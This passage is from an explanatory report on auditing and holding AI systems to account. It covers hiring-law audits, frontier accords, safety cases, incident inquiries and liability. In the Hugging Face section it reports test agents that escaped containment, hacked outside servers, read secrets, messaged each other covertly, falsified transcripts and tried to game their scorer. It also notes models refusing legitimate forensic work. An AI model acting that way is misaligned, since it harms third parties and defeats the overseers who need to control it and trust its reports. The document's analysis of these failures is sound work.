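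Kun notes that the seven stages don't include debating with the company or correcting the system. Both seem worth adding. The retailer may be able to show that an apparent error was a correct refusal, and the auditor won't know whether anyone fixed the real errors unless she comes back.

### How many decisions to read

At the analysis stage an auditor usually reads a sample. Suppose a fault affects 0.2% of the agent's decisions, which is 20 a month. Each decision she draws at random has a 99.8% chance of being unaffected, so:

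chance of missing the fault entirely = 0.998^(number of decisions sampled)

| Decisions sampled | Reading time at three minutes each | Chance of missing the fault entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 hours | 67% |
| 500 | 25 hours | 37% |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 14% |
| 1,500 | 75 hours | 5% |

If a fault affects one decision in 500, a random sample of 500 decisions will miss it more than a third of the time. An auditor needs to sample about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one affected decision. Dividing three by the error rate gives the approximate sample size needed for that 95% chance.

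The auditor also has to recognise an affected decision when it appears in her sample. If she spots 60% of the errors she reads, as the retailer's clerks did in the earlier calculation, her chance of finding the fault in a sample of 1,500 decisions drops from 95% to about 83%. She would need to read about 2,500 decisions to bring it back to 95%.

If the auditor reads 500 decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 customers a month, even if she never overlooks an error. Her report should therefore say that she found no errors in those 500 decisions, rather than that the agent makes none.

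She can read far fewer decisions if she has some idea where to look. Suppose all 20 affected decisions are among the month's 140 refusals in which a customer reported a fault. Reading a random 20 of those refusals gives her roughly the same chance of finding an affected decision as reading a random 1,500 from the whole log. But this only works if she already suspects a problem with faulty goods, and a random sample of the whole log can reveal problems nobody has thought of, so it makes sense to use both methods. Either way, she should check that the log is complete and then draw the sample herself, because a retailer that picks the sample can leave out embarrassing cases.

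### Who audits, who pays and what they may see

An outside auditor has less to fear from the retailer's managers than an internal one, unless she wants them to hire her again next year. But an internal auditor knows where the records are and can look again next month.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this dependence matters among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors there tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of hiring software in New York, cites the experiment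 as part of its evidence that auditors sometimes supply false data. Factory emissions are easier to recheck than an AI system's fairness, so an auditor who misreported on an AI system would probably be less likely to be caught.

Auditors' access is harder to settle. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify that they did. According to Krywko, evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks the proposal is naive. He argues that auditors need above all to talk to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also expects evaluators who work inside a company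 to befriend its staff and find it hard to criticise them.

Addressing one of these two objections makes the other worse, because auditors who spend enough time with the staff to understand the work are also the most likely to befriend them. Replacing auditors after a year or two would help, and accounting rules in many countries already require the person who leads a company's financial audit to rotate.

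Anthropic would also keep the right to remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo's view that any such right defeats the purpose goes too far, because publishing details of an unfixed security hole would help attackers. A second outsider could read the full report and state publicly whether the removals changed its conclusions.

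The choice of standard can determine the result before the audit begins. The refund agent passes if the auditor measures it against the 1% error rate the risk owner accepted, but fails if she measures it against the law on faulty goods, which does not allow any percentage of wrong refusals.

Someone must also be able to act on the findings. If the auditor reports only to the retailer's board, the board can suspend the agent, but customers may never learn that they have a claim. If she publishes the findings, customers can complain, but only a regulator or a court can compel the retailer to act.

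### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City became the first place in the world to require audits of commercial hiring software when Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants.

The test compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Dividing the women's selection rate, 0.4, by the men's, 0.5, gives an impact ratio of 0.8. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's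 law sets no threshold, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it.

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to half an hour each. The researchers checked the results and asked the employers for corrections. Eighteen employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The sample leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may have behaved differently.

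Nobody can know whether about 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers software that "substantially assists" a hiring decision, which the city's rules define to mean that the software's output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached in another way. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies decide for themselves whether their software meets this test. If two employers use identical software, only the one that admits to giving its score the most weight needs an audit. An employer can avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters weigh experience slightly more heavily than the score, and outsiders can't check whether this is true.

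Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer that has posted no audit might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be withholding an unflattering audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Leaving that decision to employers weakens enforcement as well as research. A missing audit gives the city no reason to suspect a particular employer, and an applicant can hardly complain about a violation when she hasn't seen her score and doesn't know how much weight the recruiter gave it.

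Employers also have a reason to stay silent. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the audit. They also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were below 0.8. Most likely, employers publish good results and withhold bad ones, although the researchers could not prove it.

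Even a published audit may reveal little. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease the software from a vendor, so usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the training data.

The city keeps no central register, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audit reports. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers or auditors had erased the old report by posting the new year's report at the same web address.

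Many applicants had not stated their sex or ethnicity, and the researchers showed that counting them could often have pushed a tool below the threshold. If 25 more women in the example above had applied without stating their sex and the software had rejected them all, the women's true selection rate would have been 40 in 125, or 32%, and the impact ratio would have been 0.64 instead of 0.8.

The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Selection rates for small groups are unstable, since in a group of ten people one more success raises the rate by ten percentage points. But Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted a fifth of the impact ratios on these grounds, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Auditors could include these groups by pooling several years of data.

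### The state comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

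The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditors' independence. Neither check covered the much larger number of companies that had published nothing.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations beyond the complaints it received or to study why it received so few, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the law makes non-compliance almost impossible to observe.

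Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers responded to the law by no longer using the software at all. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish the biases of the recruiters who read the applications instead.

A better law would make the duty depend on something an outsider can check. It could cover any software that scores applicants, whatever weight recruiters give the score, and require employers without such software to file a statement saying so, with a penalty if it is false. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms, takes a simpler approach by having the European Commission designate the platforms, mainly by their number of users. If a law on refund agents applied only when software made the final decision, the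 retailer could escape it by having a clerk click "confirm".

### Audits of frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have largely evaluated their own technology. On 29 September 2026, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

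The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for their controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

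Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to an audit too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the gaps she identifies are real.

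Two US state laws on frontier AI, as signed, don't require outside audits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing their models. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

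In Europe the main shortage is of standards. The AI Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it conforms to the EU's harmonised technical standards. Auditors can use the standard on quality management to check how a provider organises its work, but they have no standard yet for checking the system itself. According to the European Parliament, the remaining standards were still in development in October 2026. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the provider will assess its own compliance anyway. The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It directs their developers to its code of practice, but following the code does not create the same presumption of compliance.

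Set against the five questions, each of these arrangements leaves something out:

| Arrangement | What it settles | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | On what evidence: published impact ratios | Who answers, since employers decide whether they are covered; by which standard, since there is no pass mark; in practice, with what consequence |
| White House accord | Who answers: six named companies | To whom, beyond each company's own board; by which standard, other than its own; on what evidence; with what consequence |
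| California and New York State laws | Who answers, to whom, and with what consequence: large developers, to the public and the state, with civil penalties | By which standard, since developers write their own frameworks; on what evidence, since no outsider has to check it |
| EU rules on high-risk systems | Who answers, to whom, and with what consequence: providers and deployers, to national authorities that can fine them | By which standard in technical detail; on what independent evidence, where providers assess themselves |

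All four leave the standard at least partly open. An auditor can hardly fail a company that has broken no stated rule.

### Safety cases

One way to give an auditor something definite to test is to make the company argue that its system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have long had to produce them. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to decide refunds of up to €1,000 without approval. The retailer would support it like this:

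| Supporting claim | Evidence | What an auditor might object |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly refuses no more than 1% of requests | Two wrongful refusals in a random sample of 200 decisions | The true rate could be above 3% |
| No fault can pay out more than €50,000 in 24 hours | The payment system enforces a cap | The cap resets at midnight, so a fault that begins in the evening could exceed it |
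| Staff can stop the agent within an hour | A successful drill one Tuesday morning | Nobody has tried it on a Sunday night |

An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the retailer had taken a sample, set a cap and held a drill. With a safety case, she can check whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together support the conclusion. Here the claims don't support the conclusion, because none covers the leak of customers' addresses. She can also look for unstated assumptions, such as that a wrongly refused customer will complain and reach a person who can help.

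She still can't decide on her own authority that a 1% rate of wrongful refusals is safe enough. The retailer proposed that figure, and if nobody outside the company has set a limit, the safety case only shows that the retailer meets its own target.

The developer of a frontier model may argue that the model is safe because it can't carry out a certain kind of attack, and cite failed attempts to make it do so as evidence. The auditor then has to ask whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

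Companies can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board, although the fleet had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. They had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser had supported the work without reading the reports. To guard against this, the retailer could pay its auditor to write the strongest case she can that the refund agent is unsafe, and have the board read both cases.

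A safety case also goes out of date. The retailer's covers one version of the model and one set of instructions, and either can change after the audit. Desai describes a new scheme from two American organisations, AICPA and AIUC, that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents. An altered agent could still run untested for nearly three months, so the software firm should have to tell the auditor about every change, and the retailer should repeat the affected tests before relying on its safety case again.

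## Investigating an incident

The retailer's safety case left out the leak of customers' addresses. Suppose that one Sunday night a stranger tricks the refund agent into giving him forty of them. The retailer then has seven things to do:

1. Stop the agent, and any other agent that shares its access.
2. Preserve the evidence, including the log, the instructions in force that night and the exact version of the model.
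3. Notify the forty customers and the authorities.
4. Establish the causes.
5. Judge the conduct of the people involved.
6. Correct the agent, and whatever allowed the fault through.
7. Check that the correction works, preferably by having someone else test it.

Stopping the agent can destroy evidence. An engineer who rewrites its instructions to end the leak may erase the only copy of the text that allowed it, so she should save a copy first. Under British data protection law, a company has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Finding the causes may take weeks, so the retailer should say in its first notice what it is still unsure of.

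### Finding causes and assigning fault

Aviation separates finding the cause of an accident from judging people's conduct, because both depend on the same witnesses. Under the international rules on air accidents, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of a crash, but the law bars people who sue for damages from using the Board's report as evidence. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator will generally not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it was a crime or led to an accident. NASA runs the scheme because pilots would be reluctant to report their mistakes to the regulator, which can suspend their licences.

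Suppose an engineer sees an odd alert and lets a test continue. Only she knows how long she looked at it, what she thought it meant, and that a colleague had told her such alerts were nearly always false. The remark is probably the most useful of these facts, because it suggests that the whole team has stopped believing the alarm. If what she says in an interview could get her fired or be used in a lawsuit, her lawyer will tell her to say as little as possible, and the colleague may not come forward. The company might then discipline the engineer and leave in place an alarm that everybody ignores.

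Aviation leaves blame to bodies other than the safety inquiry, so an inquiry without blame need not let people off. This matters because senior managers can benefit from a finding that "the system" failed. Likewise, after the Uber crash in Arizona, the safety board published its findings on the causes while prosecutors separately decided whom to charge. The separation is imperfect, since a prosecutor can read a published safety report and work out whom to question.

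A company that investigates itself has a harder time getting candid testimony, because the managers who run the inquiry can also dismiss the witnesses. The company could hire an outsider to look for causes, promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report, and have someone who hasn't seen the interviews judge staff conduct, but it can't promise that a court will never ask for the interviews.

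### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's August technical report describes the work as routine testing of how well two models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Without instructions from OpenAI to do so, the agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help them score well on the test.

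According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the dates from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. Together with the companies' own statements, these accounts give the following sequence:

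| Date in 2026 | Event | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave messages for one another and reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 4 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal service, which OpenAI repairs | OpenAI and the supplier of the software |
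| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, mostly over a weekend | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but nobody knows whose model it was |
| 19 July | OpenAI finds that something has attacked its own systems | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learns that it already has | Both companies realise they are dealing with one incident |
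| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | Everyone |

Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its own AI-assisted monitoring. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is accurate for the activity on OpenAI's own systems. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI even contacted it to ask whether OpenAI was affected.

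OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own test. The alert of 27 June had come two weeks before the attack. Deciding to carry on may have looked reasonable that day, and investigators in a blame-free inquiry would try to find out why. They would also check whether the staff on call knew what the internal team had seen in May. If the staff didn't know, telling them would have taken very little effort.

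### Keeping the evidence

OpenAI's record on preserving evidence is mixed. When it repaired the internal service on 4 July, it also deleted the messages that the agents had left there, as Willison notes. That was a sensible way to stop the agents from sharing what they had learned, but an investigator would want a copy. OpenAI was more careful after the intrusion, when it deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to researchers, to prevent further harm while preserving it for study.

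Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. It used AI to reconstruct the events in hours, which would normally have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to an openly available model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. An organisation that plans to investigate incidents with AI should try doing so before it has one.

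The agents' own records also needed checking. Outside investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. As with the refund agent, a separate program's log is better evidence than the agents' own records.

### What the companies published

Hugging Face's first notice said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company was still finding out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls this the correct level of certainty for a first notice. On 27 July Hugging Face published a full reconstruction, including findings on customer content. It later corrected what it had said about the length of the attack, the datasets and third parties.

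OpenAI's account grew in the same way. On 28 July it added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. Its technical report followed on 26 August. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the incident as much a failure of alignment (getting models to do what their makers intend) as of security. Part of the cause was that models had sometimes earned rewards in training after getting round obstacles in ways they weren't supposed to, which can teach them to do it again.

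An outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. According to the report, they spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they wrote, except the general scope and terms of their work. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

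Even on these terms, the outsiders added to OpenAI's account. OpenAI had first said that the agents were after the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the test scored them. This affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not deter an agent that wants to deceive the scorer.

The outside investigators examined what the machines did and left OpenAI to examine its own conduct. Their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation, its planned corrections, and the earlier incidents in training. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report showed little self-reflection about its decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI did concede that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

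OpenAI's lawyers could well be the reason it conceded no more. In the week the report came out, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the intrusion, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. Any frank sentence about a manager's decision could become evidence in court. A company in that position has the same reason for silence as the engineer who ignored the alert.

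### Corrections, and a second escape

Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems in July, accepting that this would slow research down. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in some training and announced new monitoring, according to Fortune (2026). These measures did not stop an agent in a training run from reaching a public chatbot service on 20 September. The agent was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

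OpenAI's monitor detected the September agent within minutes, whereas in July the company had taken days to recognise its own models' work. Stopping the September run still took hours, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. It says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI reports that it had its strongest models try to break out of the new environment. The models found further routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. Such a test is stronger evidence than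 a statement that engineers have fixed the fault, although OpenAI designed the test and judged the results itself.

Outsiders may soon do more of the checking. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

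### The official follow-up

On 30 July Anthropic reported similar intrusions, saying that its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during security tests. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both companies had briefed the European Commission by the next day. On 2 August the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) explains that officials can demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes. The Office was also adding 38 people and opening a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026).

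*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October the Office sent both companies formal requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or be delayed until January. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

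In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency was investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The inquiry is not blame-free, because the FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices and could compare what the companies told the public about their safeguards with what their staff knew.

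By early December, the five questions had these answers:

| Question | Answer | How complete |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | OpenAI, as a company. It remains unclear which managers answer for the decision of 27 June or for running the test without the usual safeguards | Partly |
| To whom? | Hugging Face, the Commission, the FTC and several American states | Mostly, though their powers overlap and some are in dispute |
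| For what, and by which standard? | For the intrusion and the missed warnings. No authority has said which rule, if any, OpenAI broke | Hardly at all |
| On what evidence? | Logs from both companies, transcripts and one short outside inquiry | Well for the agents, poorly for the managers |
| With what consequence? | Pauses and new controls that OpenAI imposed on itself. No regulator has announced a penalty | Open |

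The missing standard holds up the rest. The Commission can't fine OpenAI for breaking a rule until it has established that the rule applied.

### Harm before anything was for sale

Most duties in AI law begin when a company puts a system on the market or into use, but the intrusion came from a test inside OpenAI. There was no deployer with a duty to supervise the system, no customer with a contract, and no instructions for use. Rules on defective products usually apply only after somebody has supplied the product. Laws against hacking usually require intent, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have had. Hugging Face can still rely on general law, such as the duty to take reasonable care, and the intrusion has prompted proposals to change who pays.

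The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to Stanciuc's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This reading has some merit, because developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce their risks, and an assessment that ignored the months of testing would miss the period when the safeguards are off. But the exemption is written in general terms, and in October lawyers questioned whether the Act covers internal research. The argument for exemption seems weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal prototype.

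Companies' own rules also have gaps in their coverage of internal models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but covers internal ones only "in some cases". California's law on frontier AI goes a little further by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

A rule that treats a model as legally dangerous only once it launches is hard to defend. The people at Hugging Face could not decline the test, whereas a customer can at least choose not to buy a product.

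### Who must report an incident, and how fast

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents, but their thresholds are high:

| Rule | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
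| The EU's code of practice, which spells out that duty for companies that sign | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other harms |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Injury or death from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
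| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours |

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but it will have little effect until the delayed rules on those systems apply. None of these duties covers the refund agent, even if it wrongly denies refunds to a thousand people.

OpenAI has signed the code. If the five-day limit applied to the intrusion, and OpenAI became aware of it on 20 July, the first report was due by 25 July. Foo's article shows only that the Commission knew by 31 July. The five days could also be counted from 19 July, when OpenAI found the attack on its own systems. Counting from awareness creates a poor incentive, because a company that is slow to recognise its own incident gets more time to report it.

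A similar dispute concerns a dormant German website that thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly took over in May and used to exchange messages. The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date decides whether the company met its duty. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported on 7 September that the Commission was looking into the case.

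The Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have met California's thresholds. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts only if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework uses nearly the same figures.

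A threshold of 50 deaths is far too high for learning from incidents, though it may be suitable for deciding when to punish. Aviation safety programmes collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents at leading companies had acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. METR knew about these incidents because the companies had cooperated. Such knowledge would depend less on goodwill if companies had a duty to report near misses confidentially, with no penalty for the incident itself and a heavy penalty for concealing it. This duty would produce many trivial reports, so it would need a simple trigger, such as an agent gaining access that nobody had authorised.

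### An independent board

On 28 July METR proposed that AI companies keep track of such incidents and thoroughly investigate the worst, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's corrections address the cause.

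Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also need the developer to retrain a model without part of its data, to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months, and suggests shorter ones first to establish the basic facts.

The August inquiry, which had six days on site, fell well short of this. Some critics want a public body with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena evidence and publish without a company's permission. A law would require companies to submit to its investigations once an incident passed a set level of severity.

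The United States has tried something close to this for computer security. In 2022 it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and industry experts studied major hacks. The board blamed a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service on a series of avoidable errors by the company. But it could not compel anyone to give evidence, some of its members worked for companies in the same market, and the government dismissed all of them in January 2025, while they were investigating another hack. A board for AI would need the power to demand evidence, members without a stake in the industry, and a legal basis that a single official can't revoke.

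Finding members for the board may be the hardest part. Few people outside the AI companies can analyse thousands of agents' transcripts, and many of those few used to work for the companies or hope to. The board would also have to keep details of unrepaired weaknesses out of its reports, which would give companies an excuse to ask for other deletions. The board itself should decide what to leave out, after hearing from the company.

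Such a board would establish causes and leave fines to the Commission and damages to the courts. It could have an effect without the power to give orders. The American transport board can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the transportation secretary has to reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department and explain any refusal. A statute could put AI companies under the same duty and require each reply to be published beside the recommendation.

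## Compensation, penalties and insurance

The victim of a harm bears its cost unless the law shifts it to someone else. Making a company pay can compensate the victim and give the company a reason to prevent further harm. But a fine may deter the company without giving the victim anything, and when an insurer compensates the victim, the payment may have little effect on the company.

### What a victim has to prove

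Suppose the retailer also uses a delivery robot steered by an AI model, and the robot hits a pedestrian and breaks her ankle. Her lawyer would consider several grounds for a claim.

Under fault liability, which English-speaking countries usually call negligence, a woman injured by a robot has to prove that a company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her injury. A model can't be careless, so her case has to rest on what people tested, knew and ignored. If she shows that the maker never tested the robot after dark, she still has to show that such tests would have revealed the fault, which is hard if the maker's own engineers can't say why the model failed to detect her.

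Under strict liability for products, she has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anybody was careless. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests that Florida's courts use to decide whether a product is defective. One is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, so that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

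Nobody wrote a neural network's behaviour line by line, so it may be hard to point to an alternative design for the model itself. It is easier to suggest a change to something around the model, such as a lower speed near pavements or another sensor. If the maker has kept a recording, an expert can replay the scene with that change and see whether the robot stops. This is the same method as rerunning a refund request with a rule on faulty goods added, and nobody has to explain the network to use it.

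The law can also make one party liable for another's acts. An employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised him carefully. The victim has to prove that the employee committed a wrong and that it was connected with the job. This rule fits software badly, because a robot owes nobody a duty of care and so can't commit the wrong. A court can get round the problem by treating the robot's actions as the company's own, or by borrowing from the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case in which an American court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a software company, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Workday could be directly liable on that theory,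 but the court had not decided whether it was.

### The EU's rules on defective software

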